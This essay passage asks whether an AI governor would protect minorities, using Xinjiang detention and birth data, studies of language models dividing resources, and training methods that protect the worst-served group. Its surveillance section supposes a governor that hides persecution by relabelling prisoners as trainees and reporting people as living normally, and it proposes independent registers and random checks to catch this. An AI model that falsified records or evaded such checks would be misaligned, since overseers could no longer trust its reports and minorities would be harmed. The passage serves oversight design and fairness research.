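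- Official reports from Xinjiang's prosecutors show that courts gave 8,136 people sentences of more than five years, life or death in 2016, and 86,655 in 2017.

China disputes the satellite evidence. OHCHR judged many of the leaked files very likely authentic but did not base any finding on them alone. It couldn't confirm how many people had been held, but concluded that the centres had held a substantial proportion of the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, at least from 2017 to 2019.

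The state's own statistics also show a steep fall in births.

| Births per 1,000 people | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 15.88 (2017) | 8.14 (2019) |
| Hotan, 96 per cent Uyghur | 20.94 (2016) | 8.58 (2018) |
| Kashgar, about 93 per cent Uyghur | 18.19 (2016) | 7.94 (2018) |

Xinjiang's birth rate fell by 48.7 per cent in two years, from well above the national average to well below it. In 2018 doctors there sterilised 243 people per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 32 in China as a whole.

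The government attributes the fall to urbanisation and modernisation. It also changed the law in 2017, so that Han Chinese couples could have as many children as minority couples, and enforced the limits more strictly. It points out that the Uyghur population grew from 10 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020. But most of that decade came before the change, so births could still have collapsed at the end. OHCHR concluded that coercion had probably contributed to the fall. Some women told its staff that officials had forced them to have abortions or be fitted with contraceptive devices. As with missing women, we can tell from the birth figures that something changed, but not how many births coercion prevented.

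OHCHR published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022 and concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It had interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the facilities. The South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says* reports that two thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment.

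In a reply quoted by WorldECR (2022), China says that the assessment exceeds the office's mandate and "distorts China's laws and policies". The government maintains that the centres closed in 2019, that all trainees have graduated and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2016. According to *Five key allegations in the UN's Xinjiang report*, the government insists that the centres protected trainees' dignity, and it has publicly used details of women's sexual health and relationships to discredit those who spoke of sexual assault.

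Exiles compiled the Xinjiang Victims Database from names given by relatives abroad. The authorities took the unusual step of checking it, and in April 2021 they said they had looked into 12,050 entries. They called 1,342 of the people invented but confirmed that the other 10,708, about nine in ten, existed. Of these, they said 6,962 were living normal lives, 3,244 (about three in ten) were in prison after criminal convictions, 238 had died and 264 were abroad. Relatives list people because they have vanished, so these shares are a poor guide to Uyghurs in general. The authorities didn't publish the names or the court judgments, so families could not check the answers.

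### A governor that follows everyone

Many of the detainees were missing from public statistics, but the police had files on them. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data on individuals and flagged behaviour such as contacting people abroad. More than a million officials also paired up with local families and visited them at home. An AI governor could probably watch people even more closely, but it is disputed whether this would protect the 10,000 in the example society.

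Supporters of complete monitoring can argue that no one has to go uncounted. If the governor linked tax, health, school, bank and phone records, it would not need a sample, so the 37 per cent chance of overlooking a small group would disappear. A destitute person who couldn't fill in an online form would still show up as someone who had stopped buying food, and the governor could send help within days. On this view, a government can't claim to serve everyone if it chooses not to look at their lives.

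Critics reply that the governor would then decide who is counted and what counts as harm. It could label a prisoner a trainee, or report that someone is living a normal life without saying what that means. Its records would also make persecution easier, as in Xinjiang, where authorities detained people using the same information that identified them.

People who fear the governor would also hide from it, as the parents of China's unregistered girls did. OHCHR spoke to a man whose wife, children and more than 30 other relatives in Xinjiang had changed their phone numbers or refused his calls. Hiding also defeats the statistical methods for finding missing people, because someone who avoids one list usually avoids them all. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 victims stay off every register, while each of the other 6,000 has a 50% chance of being on each of two independent lists. Each list would have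 about 3,000 names, with about 1,500 on both, which gives an estimate of about 6,000 victims and leaves out the 4,000 in hiding.

A supporter might answer that fear has visible effects. If the residents of one district suddenly stopped visiting clinics, a well-meaning governor would notice and ask why. That is plausible, but it assumes that the governor means well, which is what the judge is trying to find out.

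Both sides therefore need some source that the governor doesn't control. Their arguments suggest that they would accept different ones.

| Source | Supporters of complete monitoring | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Yes, as leads to investigate | Only if an independent body receives them and protects the people who complain |
| Exiles | Only after checking each name, since exiles aren't typical and may exaggerate | Yes, though relatives at home may still be in danger |
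| Outside observers | Yes, if they also look at the governor's records | Only if they choose whom to meet and can talk in private |
| Separate registers | Yes, because the governor can compare them with its own | Only if the governor can't alter them or use them to find people |

The critics' conditions reflect what happened in Xinjiang. One former detainee said that before a foreign delegation arrived, staff told people to say that "everything was fine". Two thirds of OHCHR's interviewees reported intimidation or reprisals, so a low number of complaints there would have proved little.

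Communities can keep separate registers even where the state is weak. In Sudan, researchers asked different local informants to list people who had died, then compared the lists. *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings* describes the approach as feasible, although informants often left out children and remembered less as time passed. An outside check can also support an official count. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* notes that recent studies have found no evidence that Gaza's health ministry systematically over-reported deaths in the war that began in 2023, although some critics had suspected it of exaggerating.

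Both sides might accept a test in which outsiders keep a copy of the population register from the day the governor took over, draw names from it at random and ask to meet each person alone. Supporters would have little reason to object, since a governor that keeps track of everyone should be able to locate them all. A single disappearance that it couldn't explain would disprove the claim that nobody is missing.

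Finding everyone would prove less. If outsiders drew 300 names and found them all, the same rule of thumb implies that up to 1 per cent of the people on the register could still be missing, or 10,000 people in the example society. With 3,000 names the limit would fall to 1,000. The test would also leave out anyone born since the governor took over and anyone who was not on the register to begin with.

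## What AI systems do to minorities when they pursue an average

Nobody can yet observe an AI governor at work, but researchers have put language models in charge of small simulated communities and recorded how the models divide resources. Others have studied what happens to minorities when engineers train a system to do well on average.

### A mayor with twelve workers

The most direct test is the benchmark in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*. A language model plays the mayor of a town whose 12 workers are smaller language models. The mayor assigns one task at a time, either a maths problem or a question that requires combining several facts. The chosen worker earns a commission whether or not the answer is right, and the mayor can reassign the task after a wrong answer. After each round, the mayor sees every worker's record, the town's return so far and the Gini coefficient of the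 tasks assigned.

There are 63 sequences of 50 tasks. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same workers tend to do well throughout a sequence, which makes it costly to share the work. The return is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost of producing them, and

score = (1 − Gini) × return

The researchers tested 20 models and a few simple rules. Some of the results are:

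| Who hands out the tasks | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: the most productive workers | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

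(The scores differ slightly from the products of the two columns, presumably because the researchers multiplied first and averaged over the sequences afterwards.)

Choosing at random beat 15 of the 20 models, and picking whoever had been given the fewest tasks beat all of them. General ability helped little. GPT-5, which ranked second on a popular chatbot leaderboard, came last here.

The rule that favours the most productive workers also beats every model, because its return is high enough to make up for a fairness of only 0.25. If k out of n workers share all the work equally and the rest get none, 1 − Gini equals k/n, so fairness would be 0.25 if three of the twelve workers did everything. Compared with a perfectly equal division, shutting out nine workers improves the score if it more than quadruples the return, and shutting out one improves it if the return rises by more than about 9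 per cent.

So the combined score can hide exclusion much as an average does. In the 1970s, Sen proposed a similar formula for national income, which multiplies the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient. For the example society, the score under this formula rises from 60 to 69.4 × (1 − 0.0086) = 68.8, so the governor passes.

### Are the models utilitarian?

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* concludes that most of the models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation". The results seem to support something weaker.

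The mayor's instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", so the experiment doesn't show what the models do by default. A mayor pursuing only returns should have come close to 122, but no model got above 69.46. No moral theory recommends Grok 4's result, which had both less equality and a lower return than the fewest-tasks rule.

Some of the inequality probably came from misplaced trust in credentials. The prompt listed each worker's results on standard tests of ability. For Grok 4, these results had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of tasks a worker got, but only 0.26 with the worker's actual return. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. A governor that behaved like Grok 4 would keep favouring people with good credentials, and people without them would get few chances to show that they could do well.

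The researchers also limited how much the models could write before deciding, and describe the result as a shift towards utilitarianism. Under the tightest limit, inequality rose for eight of the nine models they tested this way, but the return rose for only five. Hunyuan-TurboS's return fell from 69 to 47, which looks more like bad decision-making than a moral view.

"Utilitarian" is also an odd word for maximising returns. The workers benefit through their commissions, and concentrating the work on a few of them doesn't create more commissions. If each extra commission is worth a little less to a worker than the last, a utilitarian who cared about the workers would spread the commissions evenly.

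A few sentences in the prompt can change the models' leaning. Adding a threat of penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average (0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4) and lowered the return by about 6 points. Appeals to fairness as a value had much smaller effects. Instructions could therefore help make a governor protect minorities, but they could also be used against minorities if somebody hostile to them can edit the prompt.

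The biggest limitation is that the workers are software, not people. The prompt describes them by their scores on tests that developers use for language models, so a mayor could easily work this out, and leaving a weak program idle harms nobody. The town also has no minority in the usual sense, because the workers differ only in ability and cost.

All 20 models date from 2025. The version of *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026 still covers 20 models and repeats the claim about utilitarianism. Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026. Those models are far more capable and may behave differently.

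### Dividing goods and budgets

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested several rules of fairness separately, which avoids the trouble with a combined score. In one of their examples, three objects are worth 45, 20 and 35 points to one person (call her Ann) and 35, 40 and 25 to another (Bob). Different rules recommend different divisions:

| Ann gets | Bob gets | Ann's points | Bob's points | Rule |
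|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | Second | 80 | 40 | Highest total |
| First | Second and third | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Third | First | 35 | 35 | Equality |
| First | Second | 45 | 40 | No envy |

The last two divisions throw one object away. "No envy" means that neither person would rather have the other's share.

They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro problems of this kind that economists had earlier given to people, and asked each model 100 times for the fairest division. People often chose equal divisions, but the models rarely did unless the equal division was also envy-free. The models mostly used maximin to choose between envy-free divisions. When the instructions didn't ask for fairness, the models tended to maximise the total, which is better evidence of a utilitarian leaning than anything in the mayor experiment.

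However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred the equal division when they could pick from a list. Hosseini and Khanna suggest that generating a fair division may require complex reasoning, so these models may have failed partly because they couldn't find the division they would have picked. Newer models reason much better and might find such a division more often.

Dividing a budget is closer to what a governor would do. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 items. The models gave pensions about 15 per cent, against a real share of 40 to 45 per cent, and gave housing about four times its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models' allocations reflect what people talk about rather than what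 governments spend. Such a budget could underfund a small group that the public seldom discusses.

They also report that items such as the integration of ethnic minorities and the care of unaccompanied minors never systematically got more than 1 per cent, and take this as a sign of bias. That is hard to judge, because an even split would give each of the 72 items only 1.4 per cent, the groups concerned are small, and the study doesn't compare these items with real spending.

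One study does include a model from 2026, GPT-5.6-Terra. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates dividing treasure and asked whether their own share was acceptable. They compared the answers with those of 150 people asked the same questions. The models had stricter standards of fairness than people but were also more selfish. They almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, which people sometimes did. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with individual people 61 per cent of the time, less often than a much smaller model did. But judging one's own share is different from deciding what others get, so these results are weak evidence of how the newest models would treat a minority.

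When Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer. Suppose three out of four people accept a share and the fourth doesn't. A model that always accepts agrees with 75 per cent of the individual answers and matches the majority every time, but it never gives the fourth person's answer.

### Ninety-nine to one

The same thing happens more generally when engineers train a system on an average. They choose a loss, a number measuring how badly the system does on each example, and adjust the system to make the average loss as low as possible.

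Suppose a system must set one level x, between 0 and 1, for everybody. Out of every 100 people, 99 want 0 and one wants 1, and each person's loss is the square of their distance from x. Then

average loss = 0.99x² + 0.01(1 − x)²

which is lowest at x = 0.01. The loss is 0.0001 for the majority and 0.98 for the minority. If the loss is the plain distance rather than its square, the best x is exactly 0 and the minority has no influence at all.

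If the system could identify the minority and set a separate level for it, both groups could get what they want. The conflict arises when one rule has to cover everyone, or when the system can't tell which group someone belongs to. Both conditions can apply to language models, since one model serves millions of people and often has little information about them.

Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high rewards. The usual formula for the reward model is

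probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. If 99 per cent of people prefer A, its reward ends up higher by ln(99), or about 4.6. Everyone gets the same reward model, so a system that simply maximises the reward gives answer A to the remaining 1 per cent too.

This isn't even the average that a utilitarian wants, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but hardly records how much it matters to them. Suppose answer A is 1 point better than answer B for 99 people and 200 points worse for the hundredth. B has the higher total by 101 points, but A wins 99 of the 100 comparisons. *The Distortion of AI Alignment* (Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility can be lost when a system learns from comparisons, and finds that standard RLHF can do much worse than the best method available.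 Some of the harm that people blame on averaging may therefore come from training methods that fail to maximize average utility.

### When badly served users leave

In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues pointed out in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that the imbalance can grow over time. People tend to stop using a product that works badly for them. When the engineers retrain it on the remaining users, the minority has even less weight, and the product gets worse for them again.

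Suppose a service starts with 990,000 majority users and 10,000 minority users. Each year 2 per cent of the majority and 30 per cent of the minority leave, and nobody joins. After five years about 895,000 and 1,700 remain, so the minority's share has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.19 per cent. The average satisfaction of the remaining users has probably gone up, because many dissatisfied users have left.

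Hashimoto and colleagues proved that even a system that starts out treating two groups equally can come to treat them unequally. They also tested a remedy on an autocomplete program, using text in standard American English and African-American English, and found that the remedy made minority users more satisfied.

Most people can't leave a society as easily as they can delete an app, but they can stop going to a clinic or applying for a benefit. If an AI governor wrongly treated the drop in use as a drop in need, as it could have with South Africa's grant, it would cut the service further.

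### Training for the worst-served group

The remedy is distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of the average loss, engineers minimise the worst loss over a set of possible groups:

choose the system that minimises max over g of (average loss in group g)

This is maximin applied to training. In the example where everyone gets the same level, it sets x at 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25.

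If the training data show which group each example belongs to, engineers can use a method that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020:

1. Start with the same weight for every group.
2. Measure the loss in each group, and raise the weights of the groups with the highest losses.
3. Adjust the system to reduce the weighted loss.
4. Repeat until the system stops improving.

Sagawa and colleagues found that this often fails with large neural networks, because they can memorise their training examples. The loss then falls to almost zero in every group, which leaves almost no difference for the weights to correct, but the network still does badly on new members of the minority. The method worked much better once they limited the memorising.

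Engineers often don't know the groups, but they can still minimise the average loss of the worst-served share of people, for instance the worst 1 per cent. No group that makes up at least 1 per cent of the population can have a higher average loss than these people, so the method protects every such group without identifying it. Hashimoto and colleagues use a related method that ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to the largest losses above it.

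But the worst-served 1 per cent may consist largely of mislabelled records and hopeless cases, and the system then wastes effort on them. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Evan Liu and colleagues instead train a system normally, collect the examples it gets wrong, and train it again with more weight on those. They compared the methods at detecting blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men make up less than 1 per cent of the training pictures, and ordinary training gets most of them wrong because the system learns to associate blond hair with women.

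| Method | Uses group labels in training | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Worst-served share | No | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Worst group | Yes | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Protecting the worst-served group using group labels lowers average accuracy by 2.7 points and raises that group's accuracy by almost 42 points. Without labels in training, the better method lowers average accuracy by 7.6 points and raises the group's accuracy by about 34. The methods that trained without labels still used them on a smaller set of pictures to choose their settings, so a developer who knew nothing about the groups would probably do worse.

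In a population of 100,000 with the same mix of people, a loss of 2.7 points would mean about 350 fewer mistakes about blond men and about 3,000 more about everyone else. If every mistake were equally serious, a utilitarian would reject this trade, though a prioritarian might accept it.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They prove that a single reward model can't represent people whose preferences differ enough, and that the problem gets worse the smaller the minority is. They then present a two-stage method.

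In the first stage, the computer sorts people into groups by their choices. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their comparisons, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. People don't have to state which group they belong to, but the developer has to choose the number of groups.

In the second stage, the language model learns to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

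maximise min over u of (average of r_u) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r_u is the reward model of group u, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this training. KL measures how far π has drifted from π₀, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method improved win rates (how often a judge preferred its answers) over ordinary RLHF by more than 16 per cent on average and by more than 33 per cent for minorities, without making the majority worse off. In one experiment with the small model GPT-2, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can easily be both, which helps explain why the majority lost nothing. The result might have been different if the minority had wanted negative reviews.

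These experiments used only a few artificial groups. If a developer allows for two groups, the method may divide people by the most common disagreement and leave a minority of 1 per cent inside one of them. The system would then protect that group's average, which hardly reflects the minority.

It is also unclear what it means for one group to have a lower reward than another. The formula for comparisons uses only the difference between r_A and r_B, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would not change the predicted choices, but it could change which group counts as the worst off. The developer therefore has to put the groups on a common scale, and people's choices don't show which scale is right. Comparing one person's wellbeing with another's raises the same difficulty.

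### Ways to make protection cheaper

In some settings, protecting the worst-off does not lower the average. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) covers systems in which a central platform divides limited resources among many participants, such as taxi drivers. Tu and colleagues prove that if the participants are interchangeable, the platform can optimise a wide range of fairness measures, including maximin, by maximising the participants' average with a policy that ignores who they are. Everyone has the same prospects under such a policy, so the worst prospects equal the average.

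The result depends on two conditions. First, it concerns what people can expect in advance, not how they end up. If the governor in the example society had picked the 10,000 by lot, everyone would have started with the same expected level of 69.4, and the governor would pass even under maximin. Second, the participants must face the same circumstances, and people who speak another language or need different medical care do not. Tu and colleagues offer a learning method for more general cases, but the proof that fairness and the average coincide doesn't cover those cases.

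Another approach is to ask people what they want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a chatbot that serves two types of user with opposite tastes. It has to get a number of features right, such as the tone and length of an email. It can guess a feature from what most users want, or ask about it, which costs the user a point for their trouble. The user's utility is

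U = n − k − B

where n is the number of features, k is the number of questions and B is the number of wrong guesses.

The model shows how much guessing harms the minority in the 99-to-1 example. Suppose there are ten features, and each user has a 10 per cent chance of departing from their type's taste on any one feature.

| What the chatbot does | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
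| Asks nothing and guesses the majority's taste | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Asks three questions and guesses the likelier type | 6.3 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Asks one question and takes the answer at face value | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

A chatbot that maximises the average asks users no questions. If it asked one and got an answer typical of the minority, it would still assume that the user belonged to the majority, because out of 1,000 users, 99 majority users and only nine minority users would give that answer. It would change its guess only after three such answers in a row. If it instead asked one question and assumed that the user belonged to whichever group the answer was typical of, the average score would fall by 1.5 points, but minority users' score would rise from 1.0 to 7.4.

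Park and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that a designer who cares more about inequality should ask more questions. For a governor, the burden of asking could be small compared with the harm of guessing wrong about someone's medicine or schooling, provided people felt safe enough to answer honestly.

Randomness can also help an algorithm serve every group. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) considers an algorithm that shortlists options for people who sometimes misjudge what they would like best. To maximise total welfare, the algorithm should contain no randomness. But in some cases, only an algorithm with some randomness can achieve "uplift", which means making every type of user better off than they would be without the algorithm. Requiring uplift resembles a rule that no group may end up worse off than it started. The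 governor in the example society would have broken that rule.

### From training methods to a governor

The training results are probably better evidence about a governor than the mayor experiment is, because they depend on arithmetic that is the same whether a system labels photographs or distributes medicine. Any system that applies one rule to everybody and minimises average loss will give a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population about 1 per cent of the weight. But a governor could tailor many of its decisions to individuals, and where it tailored them well, most of the conflict would disappear.

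The robust methods need information that a governor may not have. Dissenters seldom label themselves, so a governor would have to use a method that works without labels, and those methods require more resources and protect people less. Even these methods need an accurate measure of how badly each person is doing. If the 10,000 in the example society are missing from the data, or report that they are content, the system will identify other people as the worst-served 1 per cent and try to help them instead.

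Somebody also has to choose the smallest group worth protecting. Suppose a governor maximises the average wellbeing of the worst-off 1 per cent. In the example society that average is 10, so the governor has failed badly. But if it had ruined only 1,000 people and raised everyone else to 70, the worst-off 1 per cent would include 9,000 people at 70. They would lift the group's average to 64, just as the prosperous unskilled workers lifted the average for their class, and the governor would pass.
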